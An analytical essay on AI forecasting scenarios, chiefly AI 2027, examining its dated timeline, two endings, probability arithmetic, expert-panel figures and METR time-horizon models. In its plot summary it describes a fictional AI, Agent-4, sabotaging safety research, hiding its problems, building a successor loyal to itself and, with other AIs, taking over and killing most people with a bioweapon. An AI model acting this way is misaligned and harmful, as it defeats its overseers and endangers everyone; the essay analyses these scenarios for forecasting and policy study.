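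AI 2027 covers its first year and a half under five headings and then goes month by month, so the dates become finer just as the authors become less confident. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they based 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends, while 2027 depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. They think the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. Monthly headings are a sensible way to keep fast-moving events in order, but "August 2027" is a less certain prediction than "late 2025", even though it looks more exact.

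The writers also had to make assumptions about many uncertain questions. In March 2027, for example, OpenBrain's AIs switch from reasoning in readable text to using internal signals that humans can't easily interpret. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that if this doesn't happen, it will be much easier to notice when an AI has the wrong goals, and their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". That alternative could have been a branch, but it appears only in an expandable box.

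### One vote and two endings

The storyline splits over what to do about Agent-4. In September, Agent-3 finds that Agent-4 does some safety research better when random noise disrupts its workings, as if it had been sabotaging the work. Other tools show it thinking about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. The safety team wants to shelve it and go back to Agent-3. But the evidence is inconclusive, and DeepCent is only two months behind.

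After the leak, the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The committee has to decide whether the company should keep using Agent-4.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and the company makes a few quick fixes that hide the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. The new system spreads through the company and the government, and AIs direct a rapid build-up of robots and factories. America and China make a deal to end their race, but the AIs on both sides are misaligned. In 2030 the AIs use a bioweapon to kill almost everyone.

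In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds AIs whose reasoning people can read. The new AIs turn out to share their developers' goals, although nobody can be sure at the time. Humans survive, but a small group ends up with enormous power.

The team wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them at each step. They hadn't planned the endings as a pair, but they then went back to the same branch point and wrote a more hopeful course from roughly the same premises. Lifland says they wanted to show what success would require and worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were.

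The second ending, the slowdown, was harder to write. For a while the team tried to make it work even if a delay of two or three months wasn't enough to solve alignment, but Lifland says they couldn't find a version that seemed realistic. In the published version, the delay happens to be enough. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a personal essay in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the slowdown ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles" and calls it an exercise in hope. Lifland partly agrees, saying that the people in that ending get lucky and couldn't have been confident of success.

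Kokotajlo and colleagues say in the text that they think slowing down is the better choice at the vote, but that they don't endorse many of the other decisions in that branch. Without such a statement, readers who see two endings side by side could easily assume that the writers recommend the second. They could also assume that the two endings are about equally likely.

### What dates do for the writer

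Dates expose steps that don't fit in the time available. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a two-month lead, so if solving alignment takes a year, it must either let DeepCent overtake it or get China to stop too. The team struggled to write a more robust slowdown because of this constraint. An undated story could avoid the problem by having OpenBrain pause, solve alignment and then carry on.

Dates also let readers work out how much the author is asking them to believe. If each research speed in the table holds until the next one appears, the first nine months of 2027 contain 2 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 2 × 10 + 25 + 50 = 113 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, or more than nine years, while computing power grows only at its normal rate. A reader who doubts that nine years of research can fit into nine months, when experiments still need scarce chips, can dispute that specific claim.

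Another benefit is that quantities in different parts of the story have to agree. In late 2025, OpenBrain's new datacentres can supposedly train a model with 10²⁸ operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors give the figures needed to check this in footnotes. The company has the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, and training takes 150 days. A later footnote assumes that each H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that 40% of this capacity goes to useful work.

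- Operations per second: 2.5 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10²¹
- Seconds in 150 days: about 1.3 × 10⁷
- Total operations: about 1.3 × 10²⁸

The claim holds up. The text also describes 10²⁸ as a thousand times the computing power used for GPT-4, but its own figure for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵, so the ratio is 500. The discrepancy doesn't affect the plot.

The same kind of check reveals a bigger problem in the 2027 figures. In August, DeepCent's main site has the equivalent of 5 million H100s, which is 60% of China's total, so China has about 8.3 million. China has 10% of the world's supply, so the world has about 83 million, and OpenBrain's 20% share is about 17 million. But a footnote for September gives OpenBrain 100 million, which is six times its implied August figure and more than the implied world total.

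The discrepancy affects the calendar. According to the September footnote, Agent-4 takes about three weeks to train on a large part of OpenBrain's chips. With a sixth of those chips, training would take about 18 weeks. To have Agent-4 ready by the start of September, OpenBrain would have to begin in late April instead of mid-August, before Agent-3 has had much time to do the research that leads to Agent-4. The scenario could be fixed by reducing the compute needed to train Agent-4, since its efficiency is a rough guess, or by moving Agent-4 to a later month. Neither change would ruin the story, but nobody would know one was needed if the scenario didn't include numbers.

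Readers can also check dated claims against what happens. For mid-2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. For late 2026, their scenario includes a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington. Claims about 2027 are often harder to check because so much of the story happens in secret. In January 2027, for example, only about 200 OpenBrain researchers, 50 officials and some Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. A writer can make a claim about a hidden event easier to check by pairing it with something outsiders could see.

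AI 2027 includes some details only because the story needed something specific. For example, the US Defense Department hires OpenBrain through a particular kind of contract, and the authors say in a footnote that they aren't at all confident in that choice. Marking such details as filler is good practice, but it would work better in the main text, where more readers would see it.

### Starting from the ending

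Reasoning backwards from a desired future is usually called backcasting. Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025), in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, describe a one-day workshop on the method that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington on 12 June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress. The organisers gave them two accounts of 2045 in which AI had helped people flourish. In one, AI supported local production and direct democracy. In the other, people with AI-enhanced abilities lived in harmony with people without them.

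Participants had to imagine themselves in each future and explain how the world had got there. They had to identify the key actions between 2025 and 2030, describe how later events played out, and say which surprises helped or got in the way. To keep the answers realistic, the organisers presented three historical cases about machines that displaced workers, the spread of technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth century.

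Backcasting starts from a chosen ending, so it can reach good but unlikely outcomes that a writer who always chooses the most likely next step may never reach, and show what they would require. The guaranteed ending also tempts the writer to let every obstacle be overcome. Dates can limit this temptation, but five-year periods are too coarse to show that a treaty or a new regulator would arrive too late.

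The workshop was a pilot and didn't test whether the history improved anyone's reasoning. Lempert and colleagues recommend that future workshops measure this, start from scenarios the participants write themselves, and use more detail and data.

*AI 2040: Plan A* combines a desired ending with the step-by-step detail of *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project explained why in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), written while it was planning the new scenario. The group tests a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. It believes that many proposals for handling AGI fail this test, and that the points where the story stops being plausible show what needs fixing.

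In the resulting story, the US and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and each can verify the other's compliance. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* then describes a cautious decade of solving alignment, spreading AI's power widely and keeping the changes reversible. Even at this slower pace, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Axios' *First look* (2026) adds that the plan would force AI companies to be more transparent.

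*AI 2027* bases its vote on what a frightened and divided committee would probably do, and the committee votes to continue. *AI 2040* instead describes what governments should do and how they might come to do it. This approach is more useful to a government looking for a policy, but it also makes it easier for the writer to give politicians beliefs that suit the plot.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the story seems to assume that by 2028 political leaders will see AI as safety researchers do. The story also leaves out the possibility that the US government takes over the AI companies, which the commenter thought politicians had strong reasons to do. This is a serious gap, because a takeover would change who had to carry out the plan. One way to address it would be to write a version in which the government does take over and see whether the agreement with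 China survives.

The chance that governments adopt a plan is a separate forecast and can change while the plan stays the same. Soon after publishing *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo discussed on a Lawfare podcast why he had already revised his estimate of the chance that policymakers would adopt it.

### Delays, shocks and the planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take by imagining that each step goes as planned. The MIRI essay argues that repeatedly choosing the most plausible next step produces this mistake. Its examples of what could go wrong include steep tariffs on AI chips, a major terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan, new regulation from Congress, and the discovery that an important chief executive is a criminal. A few surprises, such as a hardware breakthrough, could speed up progress, but by less than a war or firm regulation could slow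 it down. Leaving out surprises therefore tends to make the dates too early.

*AI 2027* contains shocks, but none of them delays OpenBrain much. China steals a model, America responds with cyberattacks, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. New security rules push some employees out, but AI is already doing so much of the work that losing them sets the company back only somewhat. The company also closes many of its internet connections to prevent another theft, and the authors judge that this slows its research only a little. Each judgement may be right, but it is suspicious that every disruption turns out to be so manageable.

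The essay's author expects events to go only slightly slower than in the scenario. Going through the story month by month, the author agrees with the entries for mid-2025 and late 2026, doubts that China will have stolen Agent-2 by February 2027, and thinks September 2027 is too early for Agent-4. The author also thinks a blockade of Taiwan by August 2027 is fairly likely. Such specific disagreement is possible only because Kokotajlo and colleagues dated events to the month.

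In the AXRP interview, Lifland largely concedes the point about smoothness. He gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance each month. The event is unlikely in any one month, so a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it. But over the 30 months from *AI 2027*'s publication to the committee's vote, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. With five independent kinds of event, each with the same 3% monthly chance, the chance that none happens in that period is about 1%.

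Lifland says that perhaps the team "should have sampled more crazy things happening", but he worries that any particular shock would be unlikely and that critics would seize on it. The MIRI essay accepts the same trade-off, since a story with a few strange events would be more realistic overall but less accurate about those events. The team allowed for outside disruptions in their separate forecasts, which moved their medians somewhat later, but did not change the story's dates.

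The team also changed one of its premises in a later story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), in which OpenBrain has two strong American rivals only a month behind. One objection in the MIRI essay was that OpenBrain shouldn't be treated as a clear leader, because the real companies were so close together. The change addresses competition between companies, but it isn't a substitute for including wars or tariffs.

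A writer could take Lifland's word "sampled" literally and, before drafting, list perhaps ten possible shocks, each with a monthly probability and a likely delay or speed-up. They would then use random numbers to decide which shocks happen and when, and write the story around the results. This would stop the writer from choosing only dramatic or convenient shocks. Repeating the draw without writing out each story would also give a range of arrival dates and show how early in that range the smooth version falls.

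## Working out how likely a dated path is

A finished storyline is a chain of events, and its probability comes from multiplying along the chain. The writer starts with the chance of the first event, multiplies it by the chance of the second once the first has happened, then by the chance of the third once the first two have happened, and so on. For three events, A, B and C:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

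A story becomes much less likely as steps are added. If it has ten steps and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. At 90% a step, the chance is 34.9%. To give a ten-step story even odds, the writer would have to be about 93% sure of every step, and few people would claim that about AI several years ahead.

Dates lower the path's probability further, because each event also has to happen in its assigned period. Suppose a writer is 90% sure that China will steal a leading American model at some point, but only 15% sure it will happen in the three months the plot allows. The number to use in calculating the path's probability is 15%. A reader who expects a theft can easily accept the three months without noticing. Writers can avoid some of this drop in probability by stating a tolerance, such as "within a year of the date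 given", wherever the rest of the story would still work.

### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying separate probability estimates for each step, a common shortcut, works only if the steps are independent. AI milestones rarely are, because they share causes.

Suppose all ten steps are technical milestones that depend on whether today's training methods keep working, and there is an even chance that they do. Each milestone has a 98% chance of arriving on schedule if the methods keep working and a 62% chance if they don't. Averaged over the two cases, each milestone still has an 80% chance. But the chance that all ten arrive on schedule is now half of 0.98¹⁰ plus half of 0.62¹⁰, or about 41%, nearly four times the earlier answer.

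In this example, a forecaster should give the first milestone an 80% chance but the tenth a 97% chance if the first nine have been met, because nine successes in a row would be strong evidence that the methods work. Giving every step 80% ignores that evidence. Critics often make this mistake when they dismiss a detailed scenario by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps as if they were independent.

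Treating linked events as independent can also make a path look more likely than it is. In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower reveals that Agent-4 may be working against its company, and in the race ending the committee votes to keep using it. The public scandal should make the committee more cautious. If each event has a 50% chance on its own, but the chance of a vote to continue falls to 20% after a leak, the pair has a 10% chance rather than the 25% found by multiplying 50% by 50%.

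Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) faced this kind of dependence in *Timelines Forecast* when they estimated the arrival date of the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of their methods adds up the time AI would need to close a series of gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without outside feedback. They sampled these times with a positive correlation, because if one gap turns out to be hard to close, the others probably will too.

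The final date is less certain when steps tend to run early or late together. Take ten consecutive steps that last six months on average, each with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of four months. The average total is 60 months whether or not the steps are correlated. If they are independent, early and late steps partly cancel out, and the total has a standard deviation of 4 × √10, or about 13 months. If they are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is 40 months. A writer who assumes independence in that case will give a range of dates about a third as wide as it should be.

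The estimates for the gaps were also skewed toward long delays. Lifland's median for learning to work without outside feedback was six months of progress at the 2024 rate, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 45 months. With the type of distribution he used, the mean is about 21 months. A storyline that gives every step its median length therefore leaves out the occasional very long delay and will usually finish too early.

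### The likeliest story is still improbable

Suppose a story has ten two-way forks, and at each one the expected outcome has an 80% chance. Of the 1,024 possible paths, the most likely is the one on which everything goes as expected, at 10.7%. The next most likely paths have only 2.7% each. A writer who has to choose one path should therefore choose the expected one, even though it has an 89% chance of being wrong.

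The path is also unusually smooth. The chance of no surprises is 11%, compared with 27% for exactly one and 30% for exactly two. The most likely single story therefore has no surprises, even though the most likely number of surprises is two. This is the arithmetic behind Lifland's worry that *AI 2027* was too normal. On AXRP he described the team's aim as a story "as plausible as possible while containing the level of detail that we had". He accepted that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but thought working through a specific hypothesis was useful even when it was unlikely.

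A user rarely needs the whole story to come true. In the ten-fork example, the chance that at least eight forks go the expected way is 68%. That is the relevant figure for a decision that would still be right after up to two departures from the story. More generally, the writer should add up the probabilities of all the paths that call for the same response. For example, a company protecting its models from theft needs the same defenses whether the thieves come in February or May.

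*AI 2027* shows how much less likely a full scenario can be than the kind of danger it describes. Lifland recalls that the team gave its chosen hypothesis about the AIs' goals perhaps 10% or 20%, and the whole story can be no more likely than that. Many other wrong goals could also lead an AI to deceive its developers, so the chance of that kind of trouble could be several times higher. Lifland says the team tried to give the most likely answer on the big questions, including misalignment and government involvement, and knew that many of the details it filled in were unlikely.

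### A worked example of a skewed date

The most likely date for a single event can also be unlikely. As an invented example, suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster thinks the wait for AGI has a median of four years and follows a lognormal curve, which means that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The wait is then as likely to be less than half the median as more than double it. A number called sigma sets the spread. Here it is 0.8, which gives about a two-in-three chance that the wait is between 1.8 and 8.9 years.

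The main summaries follow from the median and sigma:

- **Mode:** 4 × e^(−0.8²) = 2.1 years, which is mid-2027.
- **Median:** 4 years, which is April 2029.
- **Mean:** 4 × e^(0.8²/2) = 5.5 years, which is late 2030.
- **80% interval:** from 1.4 to 11.2 years, which is from about September 2026 to mid-2036.

| Arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| April to December 2025 | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 13% | 15% |
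| 2027 | 17% | 32% |
| 2028 | 15% | 47% |
| 2029 | 12% | 59% |
| 2030 | 9% | 67% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 22% | 89% |
| After 2035 | 11% | 100% |

Rounding accounts for the small mismatches between the columns.

The most likely year for AGI is 2027, but its probability is only about 17%. AGI is four times as likely to arrive after 2027 as during it. Because 2027 is only slightly more likely than 2028, a small change in the forecaster's assumptions could move the mode by a year without meaning much. Even the most likely month has only about a 1.4% chance.

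For a storyline set in 2027 to come true, AGI must arrive that year and the story's other claims must also hold. If the forecaster also gave the story's account of the AIs' goals a 15% chance of being right, regardless of when AGI arrives, the chance of both would be about 2.5%. Any other story told in as much detail would probably be even less likely, so the low figure alone is not a reason to dismiss this one.

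The lognormal curve assumes the event will happen eventually, so someone who thinks AGI may never arrive should first set aside the probability of "never" and spread only the remainder over the curve. With a 10% chance of "never", the 2027 share falls from 17% to about 15%, and the median moves from April 2029 to about September 2029.

Real forecasts have a similar shape. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own distribution, for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, had a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to 100 years away.

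Ord argues that most people should hold a distribution about this wide, because well-informed experts disagree and anyone who gives a narrow forecast is claiming that nearly all the others are wrong. This is a good argument against a narrow range, but it doesn't show where the range should be centered. Experts who read the same trend lines and talk to one another may also share a mistake, in which case even the full range of their opinions would be too narrow.

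### What AI 2027's authors thought in April 2025

Kokotajlo and colleagues say in their later note that 2027 was their modal year for AGI when they published. Kokotajlo and Lifland were slightly less definite in *Footnotes*, the scenario's original notes, where they called it "something like our mode". Lifland also told AXRP that the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to the modal one. As the invented example shows, neighbouring years can be almost tied, so the difference between the modal year and one close to it may mean little.

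The medians were later, but they refer to different milestones, so not all of them can be compared directly. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives figures for Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the scenario's five authors. The table also includes the people who worked on the scenario's timelines supplement.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median in April 2025 |
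|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 |
| Lifland | AGI | 2031 |
| Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Jurkovic, co-author of the supplement only | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| Three professional forecasters at FutureSearch, combined | Superhuman coder | 2033 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland were three years apart on AGI, not the two years that comparing Kokotajlo's 2028 with Lifland's 2030 would suggest. Kokotajlo's entry also needs care, because the April 2025 statement behind it was about "the intelligence explosion", and the AI Futures Project counts it as a forecast of AGI.

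The intervals matter more than the differences between the medians. For the superhuman coder, Lifland's 80% interval was 2026 to after 2050, Jurkovic's was 2026 to 2040, and the FutureSearch group's was 2027 to after 2050. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that all the forecasts gave a substantial chance of arrival by 2027. So these forecasters considered the scenario's date plausible, but they all put at least even odds on the superhuman coder arriving in 2028 or later.

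Lifland's 2030 forecast also shows how a forecaster can allow for errors in a model. His two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028. He moved his forecast later because the models might rest on confused thinking, use a poor framework or leave something out, and because other ways of thinking about the question mostly pointed to longer waits. The size of the shift was a judgement, but making no shift would have meant assuming his models were right.

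Some of the published curves were also conditional. The main chart in *Timelines Forecast* assumes no large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to supplies. To get an overall chance, the reader has to account for those possibilities. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of at least one of these events, and that a superhuman coder has a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if none occurs and a 10% chance otherwise. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%, or 34%. For this reason, Lifland and Jurkovic published a separate row of "all-things-considered" forecasts, which included factors such as geopolitics and the economy.

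Later events and arguments moved the authors' medians, and newspapers reported some of these moves by comparing an old mode with a new median.

### The dispute over giving scenarios probabilities

Many scenario planners would reject this arithmetic. Under the Oxford rule, a good scenario must be plausible but need not be probable, so a percentage is irrelevant. Ramirez and colleagues go further and hold that nobody can judge what is probable under deep uncertainty. If they are right, any percentage attached to a scenario is false precision.

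The rule suits their cases, such as that of Unum Limited, a British provider of employee benefits, which used scenarios of life in 2040 to question its executives' assumptions about AI's effect on jobs and about government intervention in the labour market. For getting executives to examine an assumption, it hardly matters whether the scenario that challenges it has a 5% or a 15% chance.

A scenario's probability starts to matter when somebody has to spend money. Suppose a company could pay £1 million now to avoid losing £20 million in one scenario. On average, paying is worthwhile only if that scenario has at least a 5% chance. Whether or not the board pays, its decision implies a judgement about which side of 5% the chance falls on, and that judgement is harder to challenge if nobody states the probability.

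Climate researchers had the same argument in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, had published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions up to 2100 and deliberately given none of them a probability. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers need to know how likely dangerous warming is, and that if experts wouldn't estimate the odds, less qualified people would make up their own.

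Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that emissions depend on what people choose to do, so researchers can't learn the odds from repeated observations as they might for a physical process. They feared that expert guesses would hide the uncertainty behind numbers with little basis.

Schneider was right that users guess the odds when experts don't give them. The obvious guess is that all scenarios are equally likely, but this makes the odds depend on how many scenarios the writer included. The Centre for Future Generations has ten endings, so each would get 10%. If the Centre had written a third ending for Plateau, the odds of every other ending would have fallen, although nothing in the world had changed.

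Grübler and Nakicenovic's strongest point is that a probability can depend on the choice it is meant to inform. A government deciding whether to join an agreement to slow AI down can't treat "30% chance of an agreement" as a fixed fact, because its own decision affects that chance. That is a reason to make the forecast conditional, with one probability of a bad outcome if the government joins and another if it doesn't. Scenarios can still include probabilities for things the government doesn't control, such as how fast the technology improves. Forecasting human behaviour also doesn't require a long run of identical cases. Forecasters regularly put odds on elections, and others can check whether their 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time.

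In a 2020 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenario planning with forecasting. Planners would first write several scenarios, then find specific questions whose early answers would suggest which one was coming, and ask forecasters to estimate the probabilities of those answers. For the Centre's Arms Race scenario, one question could be whether the US government will pay for a large training run by a given date. Forecasters can be scored on that question, whereas nobody could agree on exactly when "Arms Race" had come true. This reduces the work, but somebody still has to judge how strongly each answer favours one scenario over another, and for AGI there is little experience to guide that judgement.

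Sarma and colleagues also recommend combining scenarios with forecasts. They emphasise conditional questions because a decision-maker who knows only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given action would change that. They advise planners to stop debating precise probabilities and prepare for whatever is plausible, consequential and demanding, as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without agreeing on its likelihood. This advice helps planners decide whether a scenario deserves any preparation, but it is less helpful for deciding how much, since an agency with ten staff to assign would reasonably treat a 1% scenario differently from a 20% one.

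### What an expert panel's percentages mean

The Forecasting Research Institute has estimated how likely different AI scenarios are through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with unusually good records. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In the rapid one, it can write prize-worthy novels, do years of research in days or weeks, outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cures on its own.

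In the November 2025 results, the average expert gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. *AI 2027* describes a more extreme version of the rapid scenario, so the panel appears to have given such a future less than one chance in four.

The percentages are the experts' predictions of how the panel would vote in 2030. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, originally presented them as the chances of the scenarios. A reader objected that the scenarios were only the closest matches among the options offered, and the institute agreed to correct the wording. In the corrected version, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes it, the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the world most closely resembles rapid progress.

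Two experts could both answer 23% and believe different things. One might be certain that progress by 2030 will look mixed, with 23 out of every 100 panellists choosing "rapid" and most of the others choosing "moderate". The other might see a 23% chance of changes so obvious that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that no one does. The first expert gives "rapid" no chance of winning the vote, while the second gives it 23%. A planner therefore shouldn't treat 23% as the probability of a rapid branch, and needs to ask a different question to get that probability.

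Asking experts for the closest match also broadens the scenarios. A complete halt in AI progress would count as slow, and superintelligence would count as rapid, even though neither fits the description the experts read. The three options therefore cover every possible future, but a planner learns very little from them about the extremes.

Averages also hide disagreement. A figure of 23% could come from a panel in which everyone said 23%, or from one in which half said 5% and half said 41%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that across all the questions, about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts.

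Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The forecast dates apply only if that happens, with a median of 2050, a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

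These figures are conditional, so multiplying each by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the medians for the two questions may come from different people, but it shows how a conditional median can make a forecast sound several years earlier than it is.

The institute has also used the scenarios as conditions for other forecasts, broadly in line with Scoblic and Tetlock's proposal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that kills, within five years, more than 10% of the people alive. The median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

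If the vote shares were probabilities, the rapid scenario would contribute 0.23 × 1%, or 0.23%, to the overall chance of catastrophe, and the slow one 0.28 × 0.08%, or about 0.02%. The rapid scenario would then account for about ten times as much of the risk as the slow one, despite being less likely. A planner may therefore put most of the effort into a scenario that probably won't happen. The comparison doesn't prove that slowing AI down would cut the risk by the same factor, because worlds with rapid progress could be more dangerous for other reasons, such as a race between countries.

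### Whether vague words are safer

If exact numbers mislead, forecasters can use words instead. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post suggested consistently using a standard list of phrases for degrees of likelihood. American intelligence agencies already use one, with seven steps from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

In the 2018 study *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested how rounding affects accuracy. They took nearly 900,000 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical tournament, rounded them to broad categories like those the agencies use, and scored both versions against what happened. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. Accuracy also fell for less extreme probabilities and for questions that were not about to close.

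The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is p and the forecaster reports r, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (p − r)². The first term comes from the event's own uncertainty, so the forecaster can't reduce it. The second is the penalty for reporting a number other than p. Rounding a correct 93% down to 85% adds 0.08², or 0.0064, to the expected score. That is small for one question, but a forecaster who does it on hundreds of questions will score visibly worse than one who doesn't.

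But rounding a forecast loses information only if the extra precision was meaningful. The tournament's forecasters answered many questions about events that were usually months away, with clear rules for deciding the outcome, and they could learn from their scores. Under those conditions, the difference between 85% and 93% was informative. This is strong evidence against using vague language for near-term questions about AI, such as whether a model will reach a given score by the end of next year.

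AGI arrives at most once, under disputed definitions, and Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate against. Suppose a forecaster gives a 62% chance of AGI by 2040, but could easily be 20 points too high or too low. Under squared-error scoring, a 20-point error adds a penalty of 0.2², or 0.04. Rounding 62% to 60% adds about 0.0004 on average, a hundredth as much. The forecaster can therefore round to the nearest 5% or 10% and lose almost no accuracy.

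Replacing the number with a word loses much more information. "AGI could arrive by 2040" is true whether the probability is 2% or 90%, so a planner can't use it to decide how much to prepare, and nobody can ever show that it was wrong. Ord also warns that a minister who is told only that the timing is uncertain may feel free to pick whichever date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

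Ord divides Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution by American presidential terms, which gives a 28% chance that AI matching top experts arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. The figures would be just as useful to an official deciding which preparations must be finished by January 2029 if they were rounded to 30%, 35%, 15% and 20%.

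## Testing the model behind the dates

Rounding keeps a forecast from looking more exact than it is, but the model that produced the forecast may still be wrong. Models of AI timelines usually extend a measured trend to estimate when it will reach the level at which the forecaster expects a milestone. Without knowing when AGI will arrive, a reviewer can still test the forecaster's choice of trend, their method of extending it and their estimate of how far it has to go.

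### From task lengths to dates

The trend AI forecasters use most is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks that take from seconds to hours, then records how often an AI system completes each one. Current systems fail more often on tasks that take people longer. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so an AI with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in minutes.

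Getting a date from this measure takes four inputs: the current horizon, the horizon the milestone requires, the time the horizon takes to double, and any expected change in that doubling time. If the doubling time stays the same, the formula is:

wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. If there are n of them, and each takes a fraction r of the time the last one took, the formula becomes:

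wait = first doubling time × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025. Its two main forecasters disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work. Lifland chose 10 years, because he expected real projects to be much harder than METR's tests. At 2,000 working hours a year, 1.5 months is 250 hours, or about 10 doublings away, and 10 years is about 16.3 doublings away. According to the figures in *AI 2027*, the horizon had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. Counting from April 2025 gives these dates:

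| Doubling time at the start | Required horizon | If the doubling time stays the same | If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 months | mid-2028 | mid-2027 |
| 4 months | 10 years | late 2030 | early 2028 |
| 7 months | 1.5 months | early 2031 | early 2029 |
| 7 months | 10 years | late 2034 | early 2030 |

The dates are more than seven years apart, although every row starts from the same 15-minute horizon. The effect of one input also depends on the others. With a constant four-month doubling time, raising the required horizon from 1.5 months to 10 years delays the date by about 25 months. If the doublings speed up, the same change delays it by only seven months.

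METR can measure the current horizon and, less reliably, the doubling time. But nobody can measure the required horizon until a superhuman coder exists.

### What counts as arrival

The date also depends on the milestone. The AI Futures Project has used several:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply |
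| Automated coder | AI for which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI for which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
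| Superintelligence | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The group's 2025 coding forecasts were about the superhuman coder, and its 2026 forecasts are about the automated coder, which is similar but not identical. An AI could be an automated coder without being a superhuman one if a company would keep it over its engineers even though the best engineer could still beat it at a few tasks. The difference between a 2025 date and a 2026 date therefore partly reflects the change of definition.

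### Two versions of the AI 2027 model

Lifland and Jurkovic built two versions of their timelines model, both of them simulations. Each simulation drew every uncertain number from a range the forecaster had set, calculated an arrival date, and repeated this many times to produce a distribution of dates.

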